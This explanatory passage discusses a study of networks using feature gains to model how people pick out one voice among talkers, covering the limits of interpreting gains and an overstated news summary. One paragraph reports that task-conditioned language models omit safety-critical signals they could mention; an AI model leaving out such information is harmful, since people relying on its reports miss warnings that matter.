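Identifying which gains were responsible is much harder. A gain of 0.98 on a feature shows that the network let it through, but the feature may be absent from the mixture, in which case the gain multiplies zero. The feature may also be equally strong in both voices, or later layers may ignore it. Like an attention weight, a gain shows what the network selected, but its effect depends on what it multiplies and on what later layers do with the result.

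Human-like behaviour does not fill this gap, because quite different mechanisms can produce similar patterns of success and failure. The network with gains only on the ear simulation accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in people's scores, and the one with no gains accounted for 86 per cent. The network without gains made less human-like errors. In an earlier version of the study, *Human-like feature attention emerges in task-optimized models of the cocktail party problem* (2024), that network reported the wrong talker's words more often than people did. But Griffith and colleagues think a large enough network without built-in gains could probably match people equally well with enough training, perhaps by learning something equivalent to gains.

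*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that language models given a specific task leave out safety-critical signals that they could otherwise mention. This resembles people missing the gorilla, but the paper attributes it to how the task shapes what a model reports, since transformers lack the capacity limit that causes the human failure.

The study shows that gains are enough for a network to behave much as people do on this task. That makes them a good candidate for the brain's mechanism, especially since recordings from neurons had already suggested them. MIT News therefore goes too far in *How the brain handles the “cocktail party problem”* when it says the study shows that gains are enough to explain how the brain solves the problem.

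To explain a particular answer from the network, researchers would have to change the gains on specific features. For example, they could set the pitch gains to the values that the competing talker's voice would have produced. If the answer changed from "tomorrow" to "better", it depended on those gains. This test might still understate the role of pitch, because location alone could be enough to select the right voice, so they would also need to change the pitch and location gains together.
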